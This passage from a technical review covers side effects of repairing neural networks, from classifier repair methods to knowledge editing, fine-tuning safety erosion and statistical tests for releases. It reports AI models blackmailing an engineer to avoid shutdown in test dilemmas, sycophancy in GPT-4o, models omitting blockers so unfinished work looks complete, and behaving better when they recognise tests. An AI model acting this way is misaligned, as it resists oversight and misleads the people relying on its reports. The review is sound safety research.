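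This proof covers infinitely many inputs, but only those inside the set the developer specified. On other inputs, the new weights can do as much damage as those of any other repair. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used APRNN to repair classifiers' errors on attacked pictures, and the repair lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by as much as 33.98 percent.

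Provable repair can also target robustness. REGLO (Fu et al., 2024) repairs ReLU networks so that, for any input in a chosen range, a small change can't shift the output by more than a set amount. If two inputs are at most 0.1 apart and their outputs differ by more than 1, the output must change at a rate of more than 10 somewhere between them. REGLO therefore finds regions where the output is too steep and calculates a small weight change that corrects them. The proof doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a network that gave every input the same output would also meet the requirement.

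### Letting the old and repaired models vote

A developer can also keep the old model and combine its answers with those of the repaired one. You et al. tested five ways of doing this. Soft voting averages the two models' probabilities for each class. Hard voting uses the label that most models choose and breaks ties with the more confident model's label, so with only two models, that label is used whenever they disagree.

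The other three methods, called uncertainty alignment, estimate which model to trust more. One adds noise to the input and another randomly switches off neurons, and both measure how much each model's prediction varies. The third uses labelled examples to put the two models' confidence on a common scale, since a model with 95 percent confidence might be right only 80 percent of the time.

You and colleagues applied these methods to five repaired models, one from each data set. They show results only for Apricot's repair of the face classifier and say the results for the other models were similar. With the combination, all three side effects, measured by AAOD, NFR and attack success rate, were smaller, and accuracy stayed fairly high. They call the approach promising but note that it reduces the side effects without addressing their causes.

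Soft and hard voting always choose the same label when a classifier has two classes, so the face classifier is a poor choice for comparing them. Suppose the old model gives "female" a probability of 80 percent and the repaired model gives "male" 70 percent. Soft voting chooses "female" because its average probability is (80 + 30) / 2 = 55 percent. Hard voting also chooses "female" because the old model is more confident.

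Following the more confident model helps if the repaired model tends to be unsure of its new errors. But it also cancels a correction whenever the old model was more confident in its mistake than the repaired model is in the right answer. An evaluation therefore needs to report both the NFR and how many of the repair's corrections remain after the two models are combined. You et al. don't discuss this.

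A robustness test of two combined models should attack both together, because a change designed to fool one may not affect the other's answer. Voting requires running both models on every input. Methods that measure variation need several runs of each, which may be too slow for a car but acceptable for sorting photographs overnight.

### Repairs that target robustness or fairness

When a repair is meant to improve robustness or fairness, its side effect is usually a loss of accuracy. FairFLRep, for instance, was often less accurate than Arachne because its objective doesn't include accuracy. Newer methods include it, but they differ in how much loss they allow.

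*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) repairs a network by changing the outputs of its neurons while it runs, leaving the weights alone. It records which neurons become active on ordinary inputs and which on attacked ones, then trains another network to tell the two patterns apart and uses this to identify the neurons that matter most. If a neuron is active only under attack, DeepProv can switch it off. For others, it moves the output part of the way towards a value typical of ordinary inputs. For example, if a neuron's output is 5 and the typical value is 2, moving it halfway gives 3.5.

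To decide which changes to keep, it gives each one a trade-off score:

score = change in ordinary accuracy + average change in accuracy under attack

DeepProv limits its repairs to changes with a positive score. On image and malware classifiers, repairing one layer improved accuracy under attack by about 55 percent on average.

The score treats a percentage point of ordinary accuracy as equal to a point of accuracy under attack. A change that lowers ordinary accuracy by 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by 6 would score 1 and qualify. But it would reduce total errors only if attackers altered more than 5/11, or about 45 percent, of the model's inputs. In most systems they alter a far smaller share, so a developer would need to give ordinary accuracy more weight, unless errors under attack do much more harm.

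SHARPEN, a 2026 method from Sun and colleagues, estimates how much each layer and neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour, then searches for new weights for the neurons that contribute most. Its objective combines the unwanted behaviour, any fall in accuracy, the size of the weight changes, and how much the repaired network's internal activity differs from its normal pattern.

Sun and colleagues report that SHARPEN reduced the attack success rate by 95.00 percent on CIFAR10 and 99.80 percent on traffic signs, while accuracy fell by only 0.66 and 0.37 percent. These figures are weak evidence of robustness. The researchers used FGSM, a weak, single-step attack, to make pictures that fooled the original network. They used some of these pictures for the repair and tested the repaired network on the rest. Unless they also created new attacks against the repaired network, the result shows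 only that it handles old attacks better.

Their measure of attack success is also narrow. It counts an attacked picture only if the network gives it one particular wrong label, which is "airplane" for CIFAR10. If the repaired network labels an attacked cat "dog" instead of "airplane", the attack success rate falls although the answer is still wrong.

In fairness tests, SHARPEN repaired networks that predict income or creditworthiness from personal records. It reduced unfairness by an average of 78.05 percent, while accuracy fell by 1.84 percent. The next-best method, IDNN, which freezes the outputs of suspect neurons, reduced unfairness by less and lowered accuracy by 3.97 percent. Sun and colleagues' formula for unfairness, like statistical parity, ignores the true answers, so a network can have a low unfairness value and still have a large gap in error rates.

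SHARPEN's accuracy term penalizes only a fall in total accuracy. The small accuracy losses that Sun and colleagues report are also totals, in which newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones, so the number of broken answers may be much higher.

### The methods compared

The results below come from different models and data, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Property protected | How shown | Cost |
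|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | Right answers | Repairs of one kind of mistake broke 0.2–2.0% of right answers | Corrected only 2–12% of targeted failures |
| NeuRecoverLite with no new errors allowed | Right answers in the targeted class | Fujitsu's trial on car pictures | Corrected 0 or 1 failures |
| Focal distillation | Right answers | ImageNet update: NFR fell from 4.89% to 2.92% | Error rate 0.7 points higher, and large losses of robustness in robust models |
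| ELODI | Right answers | Updates of image classifiers | Training an ensemble to imitate |
| Weight interpolation | Right answers | Updates of text classifiers: NFR fell from about 3% to 0.8–1.5% | Up to 0.7 points of accuracy |
| RCAT | Right answers and robustness | Ten updates: NFR fell from 2.9% to 1.9%, RNF rate from 4.9% to 4.7% | Adversarial training, and more RNFs in three updates |
| REASSURE | All outputs outside the patch and its border | Proof | Extra neurons, and possible harm inside and near the patch |
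| APRNN | Correct outputs on a specified set | Proof | Up to 34% of accuracy in one comparison |
| REGLO | Limited sensitivity to small changes | Proof | No guarantee of accuracy |
| Voting and uncertainty alignment | Right answers, robustness and fairness | Tests on five repaired models, with results shown for one | At least two models run on every input, and some corrections lost |
| DeepProv | Accuracy under attack | Tests on image and malware classifiers: about 55% better on average | May give up almost as much ordinary accuracy as it gains under attack |
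| SHARPEN, for attacks | Resistance to previously collected attacks | Success rate fell by 95.0% and 99.8% | Accuracy 0.4–0.7% lower |
| SHARPEN, for fairness | Similar predictions across groups | Unfairness fell by 78% on average | Accuracy 1.8% lower on average |

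## Do corrections to language models have the same side effects?

Correcting a language model, like repairing an image classifier, can damage behaviour that the developer meant to leave alone, but researchers test for the damage differently. With a classifier, they can count negative flips, the correct answers that a repair breaks. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and uses the same weights to recall facts, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Researchers therefore tend to correct one behaviour and then measure others, such as exam performance or safety. These scores are mostly totals, so they can hide negative flips.

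Developers correct language models in two main ways. Knowledge editing calculates new values for some of the weights to change particular facts. Fine-tuning is usually meant to change behaviour more broadly.

### How an edit changes a fact

In an example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), a model completes "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "France". A researcher wants it to answer "England" instead. Experiments often use false facts because a model that gives the false answer almost certainly got it from the edit. One method for making this change is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues presented in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

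The researcher starts by finding a layer that stores the fact. They add noise to the numbers that represent "Emmanuel Macron" inside the model until the model stops answering "France", then restore the original numbers one layer at a time. If restoring a layer makes the model answer "France" again, that layer probably helps to recall the fact.

ROME then treats one of the layer's weight matrices, W, as a memory that matches keys to values. The key k is the list of numbers that enters the matrix when the model processes "Emmanuel Macron". The value is the list that comes out, W times k, which later layers turn into an answer. ROME searches for a new value v that makes the model answer "England", and adds a matrix Δ to the weights so that the old key produces the new value:

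(W + Δ) k = v

Many matrices would satisfy this equation. ROME picks the one that least changes the values for keys the layer already handles.

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits many at once and spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that both methods aim to preserve old values and memorize new ones. ROME insists on getting the new value exactly, while MEMIT accepts a compromise between the two aims. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives MEMIT's update for one layer as:

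Δ = (M − W K) Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

K holds the keys of the new facts and M holds the values they should produce, so M − W K is the change the edit should make. (Kᵀ is K with rows and columns swapped, and ⁻¹ marks a matrix inverse, which works like division.) C summarizes the old keys and is large in directions where they are concentrated. The formula in effect divides by C, so the update is small in those directions.

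Suppose a layer has one output and its keys are pairs of numbers. The layer already handles the keys (3, 0) and (0, 1), and an edit should raise its output for the new key (1, 1) by 1. The table compares three ways of doing this. The smallest weight change adds 0.5 to both weights, ROME adds 0.1 and 0.9, and MEMIT adds about 0.05 and 0.47.

| Key | Change wanted | Smallest weight change | ROME | MEMIT |
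|---|---|---|---|---|
| New: (1, 1) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Old: (3, 0) | 0 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Old: (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

ROME and MEMIT preserve the output for the old key (3, 0) much better than the smallest weight change does. But the new key is the sum of (0, 1) and a third of (3, 0), so no edit can change its output without changing the output for at least one of those two keys. MEMIT does less damage than ROME here only because it makes about half the change. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and so more room to separate keys, but it also handles far more keys.

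Like Editable Training, both methods include the old behaviour in their objective, but they protect it only as average values inside a layer. The objective has no term for safety, fairness or reasoning.

### What the standard tests miss

Researchers usually test an edit in three ways. Efficacy is the share of edited prompts for which the model gives the new answer. Generalisation is the same share for paraphrases of those prompts, such as "The country that Emmanuel Macron leads is". Locality, also called specificity, is the share of unrelated prompts whose answers stay the same. After the Macron edit, the model should still name the right country for Angela Merkel. A locality failure on a question the model used to get right is a negative flip.

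A model can pass all three tests and still contradict itself. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" doesn't change "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so a researcher has to edit both. MEMIT has the same limitation, which leaves the repair incomplete but doesn't harm anything that worked before.

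Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, found harm that the tests miss. The experiment examined how models weigh their stored knowledge against a document in the prompt. Anand gave the model a passage that asserted a different answer from its own and calculated the log odds of the model's answer against the passage's. A higher value means that the model relies more on its stored knowledge and less on the passage. Anand compared the values before and after editing, using the same questions and passages about unedited facts.

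The clearest result came from 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights. Anand made the edits with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, at cautious settings. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed the same to four decimal places, but the spread of the log odds fell by 36 percent. For example, if the log odds had been 4 for a fact the model could reliably recall and −2 for one it rarely could, the gap between them would shrink from 6 to about 3.8. The edited model therefore distinguished less between cases where it should rely on its memory and those where it should rely on the document.

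This also made the model's confidence less useful. This can be measured by having the model answer the questions it is most confident about first, then averaging its error rate as it answers a growing share of the questions. That average rose by 10.7 percentage points. When Anand instead changed the weights at random by the same total amount, the MMLU score stayed the same and the average rose by only 0.5 points. So the damage came from the direction of the change to the weights, not just from its size.

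Anand also tested five pairings of a model with an editing method. At their published settings, three of the five fell to chance accuracy on MMLU after 1,000 edits, even though every edit succeeded and the locality tests showed no damage. A likely reason is that locality tests use short factual completions like the edited ones, while MMLU requires a model to read a question and choose among several answers.

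### How damage builds up over many edits

Meng and colleagues found that MEMIT could make a hundred times as many edits as other approaches while leaving unrelated facts largely intact. They made those edits in a single batch, but facts change at different times, so a developer who keeps a model up to date will often edit it many times in sequence.

Small disturbances from many edits can add up. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated score by 0.05 in a random direction. One edit can't overturn an answer whose score leads by 1, but after 2,000 edits the typical total shift is √2000 × 0.05, or about 2.2. If the shifts tend to go in the same direction, the answer changes after far fewer edits.

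In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 sequential edits, one fact at a time, to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The edits came from CounterFact, a standard collection of false facts. Locality fell steadily as the edits accumulated, and ROME showed the same decline. ROME also lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT, and its individual edits were more likely to ruin the model. MEMIT's edits succeeded less often, which fits its compromise between storing new facts and preserving existing ones.

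Later in 2024, Li and colleagues applied several editing methods to several models in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* and then ran general benchmarks. They concluded that most methods were suitable for a few dozen edits at most. Beyond that, general ability declined, and with enough edits the model's knowledge could break down completely. Larger models and models already trained to follow instructions were less affected.

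Newer methods work for more edits, but many still fail eventually. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, restricts each update to directions that the old keys hardly use and penalizes changes to earlier edits. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), it does much better than MEMIT, but after 2,000 sequential edits, both methods' edits succeed far less often and the edited models are much worse at an unrelated task, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

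The paper also finds that making all the edits in one batch preserves general ability better than making them in sequence with either method. It presents a sequential method that, after every edit, produces exactly the same model as a single batch of all the edits so far. Some of the collapse therefore comes from editing step by step and can be avoided. However, the method is optimal only for the stated objective.

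### Editing methods meant to preserve everything else

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the collapse, each with its own remedy. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the singular directions of the weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which turns one input direction into one output direction with a certain strength. They found that the strongest parts were closely tied to general ability, and that repeated edits gradually disrupted them as the model got worse.

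Zhang and colleagues also built REVIVE, an addition to existing editing methods that keeps updates away from the strongest directions. It preserved much of the models' general ability over as many as 20,000 edits and made the edits more successful. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone that the disruption causes the collapse, although keeping updates away from those directions may help for other reasons too.

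MOSE multiplies a weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles, whereas ROME and MEMIT add a matrix to the weights. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), which introduces MOSE, reports that the method largely preserved LLaMA3-8B's general abilities during sequential CounterFact edits. The paper's main comparison of editing success covers 4,000 edits.

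*ManiEdit* (2026), a rival paper, reports a very different result. It tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sentiment, grammar and paraphrase detection after every 100 edits, up to 500. Models edited with AnyEdit or RECT had nearly zero accuracy on all three tests after 100 edits. With MOSE, accuracy had dropped a lot by 200 edits and was near zero by 500. With the paper's own method, ManiEdit, scores stayed close to the original model's.

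Each of these tests has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. A score near zero therefore suggests that the edited models had stopped giving recognizable answers.

The two results for MOSE don't necessarily conflict. The models were different, and *ManiEdit* used "unstructured" edits, which teach a model free-form text instead of short facts that link a subject to an object. Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's. A method that preserved one model's abilities may not do the same for another model or another sort of edit.

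*EngramEdit* (2026) works on models with a separate memory that stores a vector for each of many short word sequences. It edits only selected vectors in this memory and leaves the shared weights unchanged. It also penalizes large changes to vectors that the model uses often, since many unrelated texts depend on them. After 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits, the model kept over 96 percent of its average score on six general tasks. A simpler method that edits the same memory also preserved most of the score, so much of the protection may come from leaving the shared weights unchanged. However, the simpler method's edits carried over to other wordings much less well.

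The average also understates the loss on some tasks. Scores fell only slightly on most of the six tasks but further on MRPC, a paraphrase test. If all six scores had started equal and only one had fallen, a 4 percent fall in the average would mean a 24 percent fall in that score.

### Bias and safety after editing

*Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy and colleagues, 2024) studies bias in edited models. It uses a new set of edits and test questions to check whether changing one fact about a person affects what a model predicts about the person's other attributes. After editing, models became less confident about the attributes of Asian, African and South American people. Changing a person's birthplace, citizenship or gender particularly damaged the model's knowledge of unrelated facts, such as the person's field of work. Edited models also wrote longer texts that were more sexist and xenophobic,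 though still coherent.

A locality test with questions only about other people would miss the changes in field of work. The finding differs from the fairness results for image classifiers, where most repairs barely changed the gap between groups. The results can't be compared directly, because You and colleagues measured gaps in error rates, while Halevy and colleagues looked at confidence and written text.

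Li and colleagues also found that a few dozen edits were enough to weaken safety, even in safety-trained models. The edits changed facts and had nothing to do with refusing dangerous requests. A classifier can similarly lose robustness during a repair that targets accuracy. Both papers date from 2024 and tested earlier editing methods, so newer ones such as REVIVE may do less harm. Tests of sentiment, grammar and paraphrase can't show whether they do, because a model could score as well as before on all three and still be less safe.

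### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. They fine-tuned the chat models Llama 2, from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from OpenAI, on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After fine-tuning on one of these collections, Llama 2 complied with about 16 percent of harmful requests, up from under 1 percent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with more than 30 percent, up from about 5 percent.

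The researchers suggest that the model may lose part of its earlier training as its weights change, or that training it to be helpful may work against its tendency to refuse. The new objective no longer rewarded the refusals that earlier training had produced, just as fine-tuning on ordinary pictures no longer rewarded attack resistance in the image classifiers that Ghamizi and colleagues studied.

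An obvious remedy is to keep rewarding safe behavior during fine-tuning. Federico Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2023 that models became much safer when a few hundred examples of safe answers, about 3 percent of the data, were added to the training that taught them to follow instructions. But too many such examples had the side effect of making the models refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. Another option is weight interpolation, which mixes the old and new weights, but it may also undo part of what the fine-tuning taught.

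A correction can also look successful because it has fixed only the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe this problem at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously unethical actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas:

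| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the test but not in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Even if the training doesn't make the model worse, the developer loses a test that used to reveal the problem.

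The advice data contain no situation in which the AI itself has to act, yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice data also did best overall in an older version of the audits. Its lower rate in the dilemmas is therefore better evidence of a general improvement. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

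Two released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar dilemmas, has a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The models may differ in other ways, so the controlled comparison on Sonnet 4 is stronger evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that good behaviour can persist through further training. Models trained on documents about Claude's principles kept their improvement after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that score well. This doesn't contradict the results from 2023, because the later training was also meant to make the models less harmful. Training on ordinary tasks would be a harder test.

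### Two updates at OpenAI

Developers of commercial models rarely release a correction on its own. OpenAI has described two updates that improved some behaviour and worsened other behaviour, which shows that such trade-offs reach users. But each update combined many changes, so neither isolates the effect of any one correction.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects".

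OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

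An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and the ratings 0.1, the frank answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Only the weights have changed, and the ratings may still be informative in most cases.

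OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. Their approval was a poor check because the new reward signal also encouraged the model to win users' approval.

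The other update, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), compares two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This omission may lead a user to believe that an unfinished task is complete. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

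OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the models, covers the omissions in a separate section called "Blocker Deception". According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the report describes the new models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and mentions weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse.

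Mowshowitz doubts that similar scores mean similar behaviour, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. If it behaves better when it recognizes a test, part of the fall in improper actions may not carry over to ordinary use. Because so much else changed between the models, comparing them can't show whether training against improper actions made the omissions more common. To find out, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differ only in that training.

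## How should a repaired model be tested before release?

Companies that use machine learning already struggle with updates that make a model worse. *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* lists such regressions as one of two major problems in running tests. The other is that the parts of a system are entangled, so each is hard to test alone.

*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers from a range of fields about what makes it difficult to test models that keep changing, how they cope and what further support they want. A later comparison of sixteen repair methods by You and colleagues cites an interview study, apparently this one, for two reasons why companies don't adopt published methods. Developers don't trust the reported results, because researchers tested the methods on different data and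 sometimes in flawed set-ups. They also fear that a method that pursues correct answers will neglect robustness, fairness and backward compatibility. Some also worry about running time and whether a method will work on their model.

Zohra and Johnson's smaller study, *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), shows how informal testing can be. They interviewed four academic researchers who maintain networks, one of whom had also worked in industry. That researcher had found that a model did especially badly on names that sounded typical of a certain ethnicity, so they collected more data with such names and retrained the model. The repair was sensible, but retraining could also have changed the model's answers for any other name. The same researcher had scripts that write the details of each failure into a table. If the table also held the old and new models'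 answers, it would contain most of what the tests below require.

### Keep the test data out of the repair

Reusing test data inflates results in two ways, more obviously when the model is repaired on some of the inputs later used to test it. Suppose a repair corrects 80 percent of the failures it was built on and 30 percent of other failures. If 50 of the 100 failing test inputs were also in the repair set, the repair corrects 40 of those and 15 of the rest. The measured repair rate is 55 percent, but the repair will correct only 30 percent of the failures users encounter on new inputs. You et al. name DeepRepair and FSGMix as methods whose original evaluations did not properly separate repair data from test data.

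The other way is to choose between candidate repairs by their test results. Suppose a developer produces 20 candidates, and each changes 45 answers with an even chance of fixing or breaking each one, so none is a real improvement. The net change for one candidate has a standard deviation of √45 ≈ 6.7 answers, and if the candidates are independent, the best of the 20 will gain about 12 answers on average. On a test set of 1,000 inputs, that is an apparent accuracy gain of about 1.2 percentage points.

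Choosing the candidate on separate validation data removes this error, as long as the developer then uses the test set only once. A developer who looks at the test result, adjusts the repair and tests again is using the test set as validation data.

### Repeat the repair, but test the model you will release

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the training examples. *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems* (2025) reports that changing only the seed produced an average regression rate of 1.53 percent in experiments with three collections of small images. The paper's training method reduced this to 0.69 percent. A developer who repairs a network by retraining therefore needs to run the same training without the failing inputs, using several seeds, as a control.

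The sixteen-method comparison used three runs, which may be too few to catch an occasional bad result. If a repair method does serious damage in one run out of five, the chance of seeing no serious damage is about 51 percent with three runs (0.8³) and about 11 percent with ten.

The comparisons below all use the exact model the developer intends to release. Repeated runs of a repair method measure how reliable the method is, but users receive only one of the resulting models, and an average over ten runs can't replace tests of that model.

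### Compare both models on the same inputs

In the invented test of 1,000 inputs, the repair corrected 30 errors and broke 15 right answers. McNemar's test checks whether an imbalance like this could easily be chance. It ignores the 955 inputs on which both models were right or both were wrong, and asks how often a fair coin, tossed once for each of the other 45, would give a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15. The statistic is

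(fixes − breaks)² / (fixes + breaks) = 15² / 45 = 5.0

which corresponds to a probability, or p-value, of about 0.025. (The formula is an approximation. Counting the coin tosses exactly gives 0.036.) By the usual threshold of 0.05, the gain in accuracy is statistically significant.

A developer who had only the two totals, 900 and 915 right answers, would have to use a test for separate samples, which gives a p-value of about 0.25. That test allows for the possibility that one model got easier inputs. Both models got the same inputs, so the allowance is unnecessary and hides a real difference.

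The test result also depends on how many answers changed in total. If the repair had corrected 120 wrong answers and made 105 right answers wrong, the net gain would still be 15, but the statistic would be 15² / 225 = 1.0 and the p-value about 0.32.

McNemar's test only compares the number of errors the repair fixed with the number it introduced. Even if the p-value is very small, 15 people who used to get a right answer now get a wrong one, and the developer still has to look at those cases and judge how much harm the new errors do.

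### Test each group separately

The same calculation for each group gives two opposite results. In group A, with 28 fixes and 5 breaks, the statistic is 23² / 33 = 16.0 and the p-value is below 0.0001. In group B, the repair corrected 2 errors and broke 10 right answers. With so few changes, the developer should count exactly. Twelve coin tosses can come out in 4,096 ways, and 79 of those have two heads or fewer. Another 79 have two tails or fewer, so

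p = (79 + 79) / 4,096 ≈ 0.039

The repair helped group A and probably harmed group B, and the test on all 1,000 inputs showed only an improvement.

A strict correction for running two tests would halve the threshold to 0.025, and the harm to group B would no longer count as significant. Releasing the model for that reason would be a mistake. Such corrections reduce false positives by making real effects easier to miss, and a developer checking for damage has more reason to worry about missing it.

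Harm is harder to detect in small groups. Suppose the test set had contained only 40 people from group B and the repair had affected them at the same rates. It would have made about two right answers wrong and probably corrected none, which gives a p-value of 0.5. The p-value cannot fall below 0.05 when fewer than six answers change, even if every change is for the worse, because five coin tosses all land the same way 1 time in 16 (0.0625). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting harm at the rates in the example, the developer would need roughly 300 people from group B.

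Developers should estimate how much damage the test could have missed. If the repair breaks none of 40 answers that were right before it, it could still break up to 7 percent of such answers overall, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a share above 1 percent takes about 300 right answers with none broken. Developers therefore often need to collect extra test inputs from small groups, and should then report those groups separately so that the extra inputs don't distort the overall accuracy.

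### Attack both models afresh

When the developer attacked both versions of the classifier in the example, 45 inputs stopped withstanding the attack and 25 started to. McNemar's statistic is 20² / 70 = 5.7, with a p-value of about 0.017, so the fall in robust accuracy from 40 to 38 percent is unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the two percentages as if they came from separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.36.

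This works only if the developer runs a fresh attack on each model, with the same size limit, number of steps and software. Even then, two attacks on the same model can give different results, as the uneven starting values in the sixteen-method comparison suggest. The developer can check for this by attacking the old model twice with different random starts. If the two attacks disagree on 60 inputs, most of the 70 changes after the repair could come from the attack. The developer should also include an attack that doesn't use gradients, in case the repair has masked them.

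### Set the limits before seeing the results

A thorough test produces many numbers, and some will look good or bad by chance. With ten independent comparisons and no real change in any of them, at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 about 40 percent of the time. Someone who wants to release the repair can then emphasize the favourable results and explain away the others. Limits written down beforehand make this harder. Here is how the invented repair would do against one possible set:

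| Limit | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy must not fall | Up 1.5 points | Pass |
| Negative flip rate at most 2% | 1.5% | Pass |
| No group may lose more than 1 point of accuracy | Group B lost 4 points | Fail |
| Robust accuracy may fall by at most 1 point | Down 2 points | Fail |

The right limits depend on how the model will be used. When Fujitsu's researchers allowed no new errors on either training or test data, their method corrected almost nothing.

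A limit should also account for the size of the test. If the negative flip rate is 1.5 percent on 1,000 inputs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.5 percent, so the second pass in the table is uncertain. A cautious developer would require the highest plausible rate to be below the limit, which usually means testing on more inputs.

### Predicting breaks before a repair

Some repairs take so long that it would help to know beforehand whether they are worth trying. In experiments by You and colleagues on CIFAR10, Apricot took 227 hours, HUDD almost seven hours and Arachne 19 minutes.

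Ishimoto and colleagues trained small models to predict which inputs a repair with Arachne would correct and which it would break. The predictors use four numbers from the unrepaired classifier: how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes, the gap between its two highest probabilities, the probability it gives to the correct label, and the loss. The last two carry the same information, since the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability.

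The predictors' average ROC-AUC was 0.931 for breaks, meaning that they rated a randomly chosen broken input as riskier than a randomly chosen unbroken one about 93 percent of the time. The average for repairs was 0.768, so breaks were easier to predict than repairs. Logistic regression, the simplest of the three types of predictor, did best on both.

These scores make the predictor look more precise than it would be in use, because Ishimoto and colleagues balanced their data so that half of the inputs were broken. Of the inputs the predictor flagged, 85 percent really did break, and it found 91 percent of the breaks, so it must also have flagged about 16 percent of the unbroken inputs. In the 1,000-input example, only 15 of 900 right answers break. The predictor would flag about 14 of those 15, but also about 140 that stay right, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. The flags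 could still help a person decide which inputs to examine first.

The researchers also tested the predictor on inputs from the same nine repairs it had learned from, so the results don't show how well it would work on a new classifier. And Arachne is fast enough that a developer could often run it instead of predicting its effects. Later work by the group covered four repair methods and ten data sets, and used the predictions to choose a method. The choice met the developer's needs in 16 of 24 cases and reduced the time needed by 16.29 percent on average. The saving is modest, and because a third of the choices were wrong, the predictions can't replace testing the repaired model.

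### Reusing a proof after a small change

A verifier takes a long time to prove that a network is robust, and a repair invalidates the proof by changing the weights. Incremental verification speeds up the new proof by reusing work from the old one.

Suppose a tiny network's score is 1.5 − a − b, where a is x if x is positive and zero otherwise, and b is −x if x is negative and zero otherwise. A verifier has to prove that the score stays above zero for every input x from −1 to 1. A quick estimate that bounds a and b separately fails, because each can reach 1 and 1.5 − 1 − 1 is negative. The verifier therefore splits the problem by the sign of x. When x is zero or positive, b is zero and the score is at least 0.5. When x is negative, a is zero and the score is again at least 0.5, which completes the proof.

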